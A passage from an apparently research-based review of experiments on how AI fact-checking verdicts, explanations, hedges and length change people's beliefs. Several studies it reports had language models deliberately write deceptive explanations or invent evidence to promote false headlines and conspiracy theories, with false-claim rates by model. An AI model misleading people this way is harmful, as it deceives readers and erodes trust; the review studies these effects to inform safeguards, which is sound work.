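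Verdicts on real posts are also less clear-cut than those in headline experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that, on a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite later figures for 188 posts, on which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. On 13.6% of the posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

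Most posts that people ask an AI to check would otherwise go unchecked. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample displayed a community note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that had one. AI may also be displacing community notes. According to the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived on X than expected from earlier trends.

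*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each claim separately, so that neither influences the other, and that a second person decides when they disagree. Across ten datasets, including DeVerna and colleagues' headlines, this method was 4.45 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it would be hard to find enough people to do this for the volume of requests on X.

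### Why the 2023 and 2026 results differ

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbot had more effect than ChatGPT did in 2023: it could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, the headlines were all recent, and people could ask it questions instead of reading fixed answers. The first reason fits the results for true headlines well. ChatGPT confirmed few of them and wrongly rejected others, so a better model should help more.

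Better accuracy can't explain the difference in results for false headlines. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, but its 18 correct verdicts didn't reduce belief. Correct verdicts in 2026 lowered trust by about 0.8 points. GPT-3.5's explanations may have been less convincing, but human checks that plainly called the same headlines false also had little effect. This suggests that the headlines, the participants or the question also affected the results. For example, people who believe an obviously satirical headline may not be reading closely enough for a check to help.

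Participants also gave yes/no answers in the 2023 experiment but trust ratings in the 2026 one, and a rating can change when a yes/no answer would stay the same. Berger and colleagues found that people often keep their original answer. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it 34% of the time, and people who disagreed with incorrect advice gave up their own right answer 20% of the time. Trust ratings may therefore make a chatbot look more influential than yes/no answers do.

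Having people question the chatbot probably mattered too. Participants in the 2026 study had to have at least one exchange with it before giving a second rating, whereas those in the 2023 study could skip the text under a headline. A conversation also lets people raise their own doubts. But the model, headlines, format and measure all differed between the studies, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

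Neither experiment had a group that saw only the verdict, so neither can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. The drop of about one point after a wrong "False" might come from the word itself, the reasons that followed, the cited sources or the conversation. ChatGPT's undecided answers in 2023 come closest to testing reasons without a verdict, and with those, belief rose for two headlines and hardly changed for 13.

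## Explanations written to support a false verdict

To isolate the effect of explanations, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, 2024) compared people who saw right and wrong verdicts with GPT-3's explanations to people who saw the verdicts alone. Explanations made wrong verdicts on news headlines more persuasive, but had no clear effect on trivia. The researchers also conclude that wrong explanations persuade people more than right ones, but their evidence for this is weaker.

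### Headlines and trivia, with and without reasons

In this preregistered experiment, 1,192 Americans rated 20 claims each. About half saw only news headlines, such as the true "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" and the false "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize", and the rest saw only trivia. Participants rated each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and about half of the participants saw an explanation with every verdict.

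The researchers call the explanations for wrong verdicts "deceptive" because they had GPT-3 argue for answers they knew were wrong. A model can also write an explanation for a wrong verdict by mistake, as ChatGPT did for some true headlines in 2023.

In 2025 the researchers published the headline results as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They report that a bare wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72, and that explanations added 0.32 and −0.72. The figures for true headlines are easy to misread. In the regression, −1.72 and −0.72 measure how much the effects on true headlines differ from those on false ones, so the effects on true headlines are sums:

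bare wrong verdict: 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01

wrong verdict with explanation: −1.01 + 0.32 − 0.72 = −1.41

A wrong verdict without an explanation therefore lowered belief in true headlines by about one point, not 1.72. These effects also compare wrong verdicts with right ones, rather than with getting no help. The table shows the average ratings that the regression implies.

| Headline and verdict | Bare verdict | Verdict with explanation |
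|---|---|---|
| False, called false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False, called true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True, called true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True, called false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. Adding one to a correct verdict moved belief in the right direction by 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones. When verdicts came with explanations, the verdict itself accounted for about 70% of the gap in ratings between correct and wrong verdicts.

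The extra quarter of a point was enough to change which headlines people believed more. They believed true headlines 0.22 points more than false ones after wrong verdicts without explanations, but false headlines 0.28 points more than true ones after wrong verdicts with explanations.

Explanations widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the AI was right and narrowed it by 0.50 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 69% of the time (0.50/0.72). Above that accuracy, readers would do better with explanations than with bare verdicts, if they reacted as these participants did. The same calculation with Kim and colleagues' acceptance rates gives a threshold of about 43%, so the estimate depends heavily on which study is used.

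With trivia, the verdict alone changed people's beliefs more. Without an explanation, a wrong verdict raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true trivia by 1.38, compared with a correct one. Adding an explanation had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about facts they have no personal stake in. But Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers to factual questions, so the difference may not hold generally. The 2025 version leaves the trivia results out of its main text, which makes the effect of explanations look more consistent than it was.

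### Persuasive power or room to move

People changed their ratings more after wrong explanations than after right ones, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true headlines. Both versions of the paper take their title from this comparison, although the researchers did not preregister it. They suggest that wrong explanations may be novel and emotional, qualities that help false news spread.

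A simpler possibility, as with the trust ratings in the 2026 headline study, is that readers have more room to change their ratings after a wrong verdict, because wrong verdicts more often contradict what they already think. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can lower the rating by only one point if the AI correctly calls the headline false, but can raise it by three if the AI wrongly calls it true.

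The published averages allow a rough check. After right explanations, false headlines averaged 1.61 and ratings had changed by 0.39 on average, so they can't have started above 2.00. After wrong explanations they averaged 2.64, with an average change of 0.68, so they can't have started below 1.96. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. (This assumes that chance decided which headlines got a wrong verdict.)

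| Explained verdict | Average change | Room in that direction | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, called false | 0.39 | 1.0 | 40% |
| False headline, called true | 0.68 | 3.0 | 23% |
| True headline, called true | 0.54 | 1.7 | 31% |
| True headline, called false | 0.94 | 2.3 | 41% |

Measured this way, wrong explanations are not generally more persuasive than correct ones. Explanations for "false" moved people about 40% of the way to the end of the scale, whether the explanations were right or wrong. Explanations for "true" moved people less, especially when the explanations were wrong. Comparing people who gave the same first rating would be a better test than these averages, but the published results give little reason to think wrong explanations are inherently more convincing.

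In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet chat with quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, and try to steer them towards one of two options. They chose its option 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. Claude may still have been about as persuasive when it was wrong, because quiz takers would have got many questions right without it. If they would have scored 71% alone, for example, Claude raised the share of answers matching its option by about 17 percentage points in both cases.

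In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) measured trust instead of belief. More than 200 people reported nearly the same trust in persuasive explanations for wrong answers as in ordinary explanations for correct ones.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A fairer comparison would start people near the middle of the scale. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that an AI had about as much room to raise belief as to lower it. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with an LLM instructed to argue for or against the theory.

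When the researchers let GPT-4o invent evidence, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points. Three of the newer models used in the fourth experiment also shifted belief substantially in both directions.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
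|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

(The first two columns are points on the 100-point scale.)

Averaged over the three models, belief moved by about 20 points toward either truth or falsehood. When belief had equal room to move either way, neither shift was clearly larger on average, which supports the simpler interpretation of the main results.

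The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation and responded to each person's own reasons for belief and doubt, so the effects of these conversations are a poor guide to what a short explanation under a headline would do. As in the 2026 headline study, no group went without a conversation, so some of the change may come from rating the same theory twice.

Accurate arguments did have some advantages. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it. The share rose by 8.8 points after Claude argued for it, which was the largest increase for any model, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.057). People may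 be more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe.

It is unclear whether people sensed something wrong with the misleading conversations. The paper's abstract reports that people found the AI more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy. But a later pooled analysis of all four experiments in the paper finds that people rated the AI higher when it argued against one.

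### Reasons that don't support the verdict

Readers may resist an explanation if its reasons don't support its verdict. An explanation is logically valid if its verdict must be right whenever its reasons are true. For the true headline about Biden visiting troops in Poland, GPT-3's explanation for "false" was that he had never visited troops there. This is wrong, but the verdict follows from it, so the explanation is valid. For the false headline about Fauci's Nobel Peace Prize, the explanation for "true" was that he had received an honor for research into HIV. Even if he had, the honor might not have been a Nobel Peace Prize, so this explanation is invalid.

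Danry and colleagues found that when the AI called a false headline true, invalid explanations were less persuasive than valid ones. Compared with correct verdicts, wrong ones raised belief by 0.92 points with a valid explanation and 0.57 with an invalid one, a difference of −0.35 (p = 0.02). When the AI called a true headline false, validity made no significant difference. The 2024 preprint mistakenly describes the −0.35 difference as an increase in belief, which contradicts both the coefficient and the heading above the sentence, but the 2025 version corrects this.

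The evidence for this effect is weak. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, and four of those had valid explanations for the wrong verdict. The other seven had invalid explanations, but they included some of the least plausible headlines, such as "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", so people may have resisted them because of the headlines rather than the faulty logic. The regression table also lists all 11,780 headline ratings, including those from people who saw no explanation, although the text describes an analysis of explanations only.

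Some of the classifications are debatable too. One false headline said that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. GPT-3 argued that the headline was true, and the researchers marked its argument as valid, even though the argument mentions only an offer to buy Facebook.

After seeing their results, the researchers behind the preprint also used GPT-4 to estimate how strongly the public would think each explanation supported its verdict. Wrong explanations with higher scores moved belief more, on both true and false headlines. GPT-4's estimates of how believable the individual facts would seem were not significantly related to the change in belief. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations lost their persuasive effect when they contradicted themselves.

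The researchers recommend teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. But by their own classification, half of the explanations for wrong verdicts on headlines were logically valid, so this training wouldn't help readers catch them. Half of the explanations for right verdicts were invalid, so readers who learned to look for bad logic might also reject correct verdicts.

### Which readers resist

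Danry and colleagues found no clear evidence that cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first, intuitive answer, protected people from wrong verdicts or from the explanations for them. In earlier research, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at recognizing false news. Danry's team measured it with only three puzzles, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

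They also report that explanations increased belief in false headlines more among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic, and suggest that overconfidence may make such people more susceptible. The full regression supports a milder conclusion, that explanations seem to have removed most of the advantage these people had without making them more gullible than others. When a wrong verdict came without an explanation, each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge was associated with 0.16 points less belief in a false headline. When it came with one, the difference was 0.05 points. Participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel informed. Real expertise may protect people better, as it seemed to for the journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study.

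Trust in AI made a larger difference. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong verdicts when it gave no explanation. Adding explanations didn't significantly strengthen this tendency. But participants rated their trust after the task, so accepting the AI's verdicts may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to accept the verdicts.

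The conspiracy experiments avoided that problem by measuring trust beforehand. The researchers added how far the AI could raise a person's belief to how far it could lower it. This total was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Frequent users may have learned to be more critical, although the experiments can't show whether they did. Low trust also has a drawback, because the people who were harder to mislead were also harder to correct.

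Findings on other traits are less consistent. Fan and colleagues found that younger people and people with less formal education were more vulnerable to wrong explanations. In the conspiracy experiments, education made only a small difference, and age, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference.

### Safeguards in the AI and later corrections

In the third conspiracy experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then failed to argue for the conspiracy in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. In those conversations, belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.4 points. When GPT-4o did argue for the conspiracy, it was 64% as persuasive as it had been without the truthfulness instruction. The instruction did not make its arguments against conspiracies less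 effective.

The remaining effect shows why checking individual facts isn't enough. An AI can mislead people with accurate statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, much as the tea-bag explanation left out the words "not all". Even without the instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims in support of conspiracies were accurate.

GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three newer models argued for the conspiracy in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this behavior depended on how the developer had built the model, not on greater ability alone.

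Corrections also worked. After the misleading conversations, participants read a warning that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. Their belief typically fell below its original level. But participants got the warning and the correction immediately, and people who read a wrong answer on a search page seldom get either.

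## Which features of an explanation change belief

Comparing an explanation with a bare verdict shows how persuasive the whole explanation is, but not which features make it persuasive. An explanation contains more facts and words than a verdict, and its tone may be more or less confident. Experiments that vary these features suggest that arguments based on facts matter most for changing firmly held beliefs. Length and tone affect how confident readers are in an answer, but they help readers spot errors only if they reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

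### Detail and tone

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses in a preregistered experiment with 304 Americans. Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, then rated each one again after reading an AI's response to it. Sparse responses contained one fact, one named source and at most one statistic, while detailed ones contained at least two of each.

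Both kinds came in three tones. Low-confidence responses used hedges such as "might" or "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones used phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones used neither. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each medium-confidence response in the other two tones without changing the content. The name "medium confidence" is slightly misleading, because these responses were plain statements in the LLM's default style and didn't express moderate confidence.

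Participants rated each claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) and couldn't choose 50. The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that a negative number means the person leans towards "false", and defined two measures:

belief switch = 1 if *before* × *after* < 0, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = *a* × (*after* − *before*)

Here *a* is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose the AI supports a claim and a reader's rating rises from 40 to 55. The centred ratings are −10 and +5. Their product is negative, so this is a belief switch. Another reader, who already leaned towards "true", goes from 70 to 90. This reader's belief shift is 1 × (40 − 20) = 20 points, more than the first reader's 15, but it isn't a switch because both centred ratings are positive.

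| Comparison | Odds of a belief switch | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rather than sparse | 2.4 times as high | +3.7 points |
| Plain rather than hedged | 2.1 times as high | +5.8 points |
| Assertive rather than hedged | no significant change | +3.4 points |

(These figures come from the paper's regression coefficients and cover both factual claims and opinions. The first row strictly applies to hedged responses and the other two to sparse ones, because those are the model's reference levels.)

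Detailed responses in a plain tone changed beliefs most. The researchers conclude that an overconfident tone discourages people from switching sides, but they compare the assertive and plain tones only with the hedged one. The belief-shift estimates for the plain and assertive tones differ by 2.4 points, about twice the standard error, which is at most suggestive evidence that plain statements persuade more than assertive ones.

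On factual claims, participants' agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. This net increase of 16.7 percentage points equals nearly half of the 36.7% of first answers that disagreed with the AI. On opinions, where the AI supported the participant's view half the time, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know this. Like most experiments on misinformation labels, the study therefore can't show whether detail would have made wrong answers equally persuasive. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims. Because the AI was always right, a low score meant disagreeing with it, so this may have removed some of the people who resisted it most. But the effect on average agreement must be small. Even if all ten had rejected every answer, final agreement would have been about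 77.5% instead of 80.0%.

A bigger problem is that the detailed responses had more facts, statistics and named sources, and were presumably longer, so any of these differences could have changed beliefs. The sources were only names, such as "Encyclopedia Britannica, 2016", and participants were told not to look anything up. Links helped readers catch wrong answers in the 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, but participants here had no links to open, so the sources could only make an answer look well supported.

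Participants misidentified the AI's position in 9.8% of cases, perhaps partly because its responses to factual claims answered a related question and left readers to work out the verdict. Beliefs moved against the AI's position in 19.3% of cases. This happened after 22.7% of hedged responses and about 17.5% of responses in each other tone. Some readers may therefore treat a hedge as a reason to believe the opposite, which would be a mistake if the hedged response is still more likely to be right than wrong.

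### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations for answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each answer came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answer stayed the same whatever the length of the explanation, so answers with longer explanations were no more accurate.

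People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The data favored no difference between long explanations and none by about four to one.

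In a related experiment with ordinary explanations, the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, while people reading the explanations did so about 59% to 60% of the time. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information about reliability that those probabilities contained.

Steyvers and colleagues attribute the effect of length to shallow processing, in which people use the amount of text as a cue to its quality. This is plausible, but the long explanations also contained more reasons, and a reader who accepted those reasons would also become more confident. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would need to add words without adding reasons.

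The multiple-choice questions were difficult enough that most participants had little knowledge to check the AI's reasons against. Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, their accuracy was 51%, close to the model's 52%. The results are therefore most relevant to unfamiliar topics, where readers have few other clues to an answer's quality.

### Hedging

If a confident tone makes people trust an answer, hedging might make them more careful. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an AI's answer instead of checking it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably rests on about 25 judgments, but the overall range is too wide to be chance.

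*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in complete answers. Its 404 participants answered eight yes/no medical questions, and most saw answers from a fictional search engine. These answers were based on real output that the researchers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical, and the hedges were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones.

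First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but neither was statistically significant. People without the AI scored 74.2%, slightly higher than any group that had it. Everyone could use the internet, and nearly all of the people without the AI did, so their score doesn't measure unaided accuracy. Only about a fifth of those who saw unhedged AI answers ran their own searches.

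The researchers also compared right and wrong answers in an exploratory analysis. The table shows the share of answers people accepted, calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
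| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI (same answer by chance or research) | 77.9% | 35.3% |

(The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.)

The table complicates the paper's conclusion that first-person hedges work better. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and first-person hedges by 8.4. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them more careful with every answer. First-person hedges also made them less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a reason to avoid such phrasing.

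Both kinds of hedge also led people to reject some right answers. Within each group, first-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by 3.0 points compared with unhedged answers, and impersonal hedges lowered it by 11.7. If an AI added hedges at random, the gains from rejecting wrong answers and the losses from rejecting right ones would cancel out when it was right about 74% of the time for first-person hedges (8.4/11.4), or 57% for impersonal ones (15.2/26.9). Above those levels, random hedging would make readers less accurate, unless the general increase in caution made up for it. An accurate model therefore needs to hedge selectively.

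Steyvers and colleagues simulated selective hedging by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's tone happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model considered doubtful. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers didn't improve, because they rarely knew a better answer than the one they doubted. Selective hedging would probably help more if people could look things up, as they could in the medical experiment.

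Telling a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. But when prompted for a long explanation with low confidence, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader might reject the right answer because of this error rather than the words "not sure". The medical experiment avoided this problem by changing only the opening phrase.

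General disclaimers give readers even less help in deciding which answers to check, because they apply equally to every answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept incorrect answers even though the major platforms warn that their models make mistakes. A short explanation of why the AI is unsure about a particular claim could be more informative, and Warren and colleagues tested such explanations.

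### Confident wording in different languages

The effect of a hedge also depends on how often people hear hedges in ordinary speech. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in both languages, so differences between languages are less likely to come from personality or general trust in AI.

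The researchers separately had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. The table shows how often people relied on strongly confident phrases and how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used one.

| Language | Reliance on confident phrases | Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Estimated overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
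| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the other two. In English, about 7.5% of confidently worded answers would be both wrong and accepted. The estimate reached 55% for the smallest Llama model in Japanese. These error rates come from 2024 models and no longer represent today's best models, but the differences in how people interpret the wording are still relevant.

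The Japanese result shows why adding more hedges may not work. GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak, in line with how Japanese speakers write and talk. But the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. If a phrase like "I think" is a normal way of being polite, it gives people little reason to doubt the answer.

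The estimates of overreliance are rough because they combine people's reactions to geography trivia with models' errors on exam questions, and assume that people rely on a confident phrase equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. This assumption was unavoidable in the experiment because participants didn't see the rest of the answer. In practice, an implausible answer or a weak explanation might lead some people to check.

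Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly confident ones, and that LLMs rarely express confidence or doubt unless asked to. Wu and colleagues similarly found that plain responses changed beliefs at least as much as assertive ones. The plain statements that LLMs produce by default therefore seem to be persuasive without added confidence. Training may reinforce this style. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models learn to write long, convincing explanations because human raters prefer them.

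### Removing the facts

The experiments on length and hedging mostly used questions on which participants had no strong opinion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied people with firm beliefs in *Just the Facts* (2026). They had previously found that conversations with an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, they removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

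Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory in the first experiment, and GPT-5.2 did so in the second. The table shows how far belief fell.

| Version | What changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | nothing | 10.9 |
| Just the Facts | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
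| Concise | AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| No Facts | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard dialogue | nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | one tailored message instead of a dialogue | 11.8 |
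| Unrelated dialogue | conversation about another topic | 1.4 |

Only the No Facts version was clearly less effective than the standard dialogue. Belief fell by 3.8 points after it, but some of that fall may not be due to persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points after the unrelated conversations in the second experiment.

The Concise version is the most useful for judging the effect of length. It cut the AI's side of the conversation from an average of 1,226 words to 588, but the number of factual claims fell by only a third, from 26.2 to 17.7. The AI mostly cut friendly and rhetorical material, and belief fell at least as much as in the longer conversations. This is consistent with the finding that longer explanations raise confidence, because even the concise conversations were several times longer than the explanations Steyvers and colleagues used, and extra words may matter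 less once a text already contains many reasons.

The single message is closer to a verdict explanation than a dialogue is, and it retained an estimated 79% of the standard dialogue's effect. But it was tailored to what the person had written about their belief. An explanation under a headline is the same for every reader, so it may miss a reader's particular reason for believing the claim.

The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. Warmth, apparent neutrality or length could therefore each contribute a few points without being detected. The results do show that a large effect doesn't require any of these features.

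In the "No Facts" version, the AI had to avoid counterarguments and reasoning as well as evidence. It told people that the theory was false, then used analogies, stories and appeals to empathy. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The comparison therefore shows that the AI needed some combination of facts, sources and reasoning, but not which of them was essential.

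An analysis of the conversations found that belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on factual rebuttals and when it cited more sources and experts. Rapport and storytelling had no clear association with the change. These correlations may not be causal, because the AI may have found better evidence against theories that were easier to refute. However, they are consistent with people's own accounts. Those whose belief fell mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness.

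### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

These results suggest that fluent writing alone is not enough to change a firm belief. The same capable model produced the No Facts conversations and used plenty of rhetoric in them, but they lacked content that, if true, would give someone a reason to change their mind.

But Costello and colleagues didn't vary whether the AI's facts were true. An invented statistic can be as specific and relevant as a real one, and someone who can't check it may respond in the same way. In the earlier experiments where AI argued for conspiracy theories, models that could invent evidence raised belief about as much as they lowered it when arguing against the theories. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues similarly found that people rated justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally.

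If a source's statistics are usually right, it makes sense for readers to give some weight to a new one without looking it up. Readers also pay some attention to content, since explanations are less persuasive when they contradict themselves, and perhaps when their reasons don't logically support the verdict. But readers who do both can still be misled by a consistent explanation built on false facts.

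To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment could vary separately whether the stated facts are true and whether they support the verdict. Length, tone, the number of facts and the named sources would stay the same. Suppose an AI wrongly confirms the claim, which Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used, that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Its explanation could include any of these facts:

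| | Supports the verdict | Has no bearing on it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Brazil is the continent's most populous country. | Brazil's official language is Portuguese. |
| Invented | Brazil has 300 million of the continent's 430 million people. | Brazil has 40 states. |

Readers would be responding to form if all four explanations raised belief equally compared with a bare verdict, and to content if only the two in the "supports" column did. Letting half of the participants look up the facts would then show whether they can take the accuracy of that content into account. The invented population figure should lose its effect only among people who check it.

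The experiment would also need true claims. No true fact can prove the false claim that most South Americans live in Brazil, so the invented figure supports it more strongly than any true one could, and might persuade more people for that reason alone. For a true claim, researchers could match real and invented facts for how strongly they support it. Any remaining difference in persuasion would then be better evidence that readers can recognize real facts.

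## Showing evidence or opposing arguments beside the verdict

Readers can't tell a real fact from an invented one unless they have something to check it against. A fact-checking tool can show the evidence behind its verdict, or have a second AI argue the other side. It can also give readers less information, by asking a question instead of giving an answer, or by showing an explanation only to people who doubt the tool. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, and most of them slow readers down, make them reject more correct verdicts, or both.

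### Evidence on the same screen

In a study by Warren and colleagues, all 208 participants could click to open either of two short evidence passages on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of about 70. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdicts, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

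The AI was right about four of the eight claims. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| People who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explaining the verdict raised the use of correct verdicts by 3.3 points and of wrong ones by 4.0 points. Explaining the uncertainty lowered the use of correct verdicts by 1.4 points and of wrong ones by 3.4 points. None of these differences was significant, and the paper concludes that explanations don't necessarily lead to overreliance when people can see the evidence.

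However, the study was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a "medium" effect. The final version of the paper, reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a test of overreliance alone (p = 0.31). That result implies a standard deviation of about 28 points in individual rates of overreliance, so the 95% confidence interval for the 4.0-point rise runs from about −5 to +13. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was about 13 points or more.

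Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that adding an explanation to an answer with source links raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points. That is well inside the 2026 study's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The 2026 result is good evidence against a very large increase in overreliance, but it is consistent with either a moderate increase or none.

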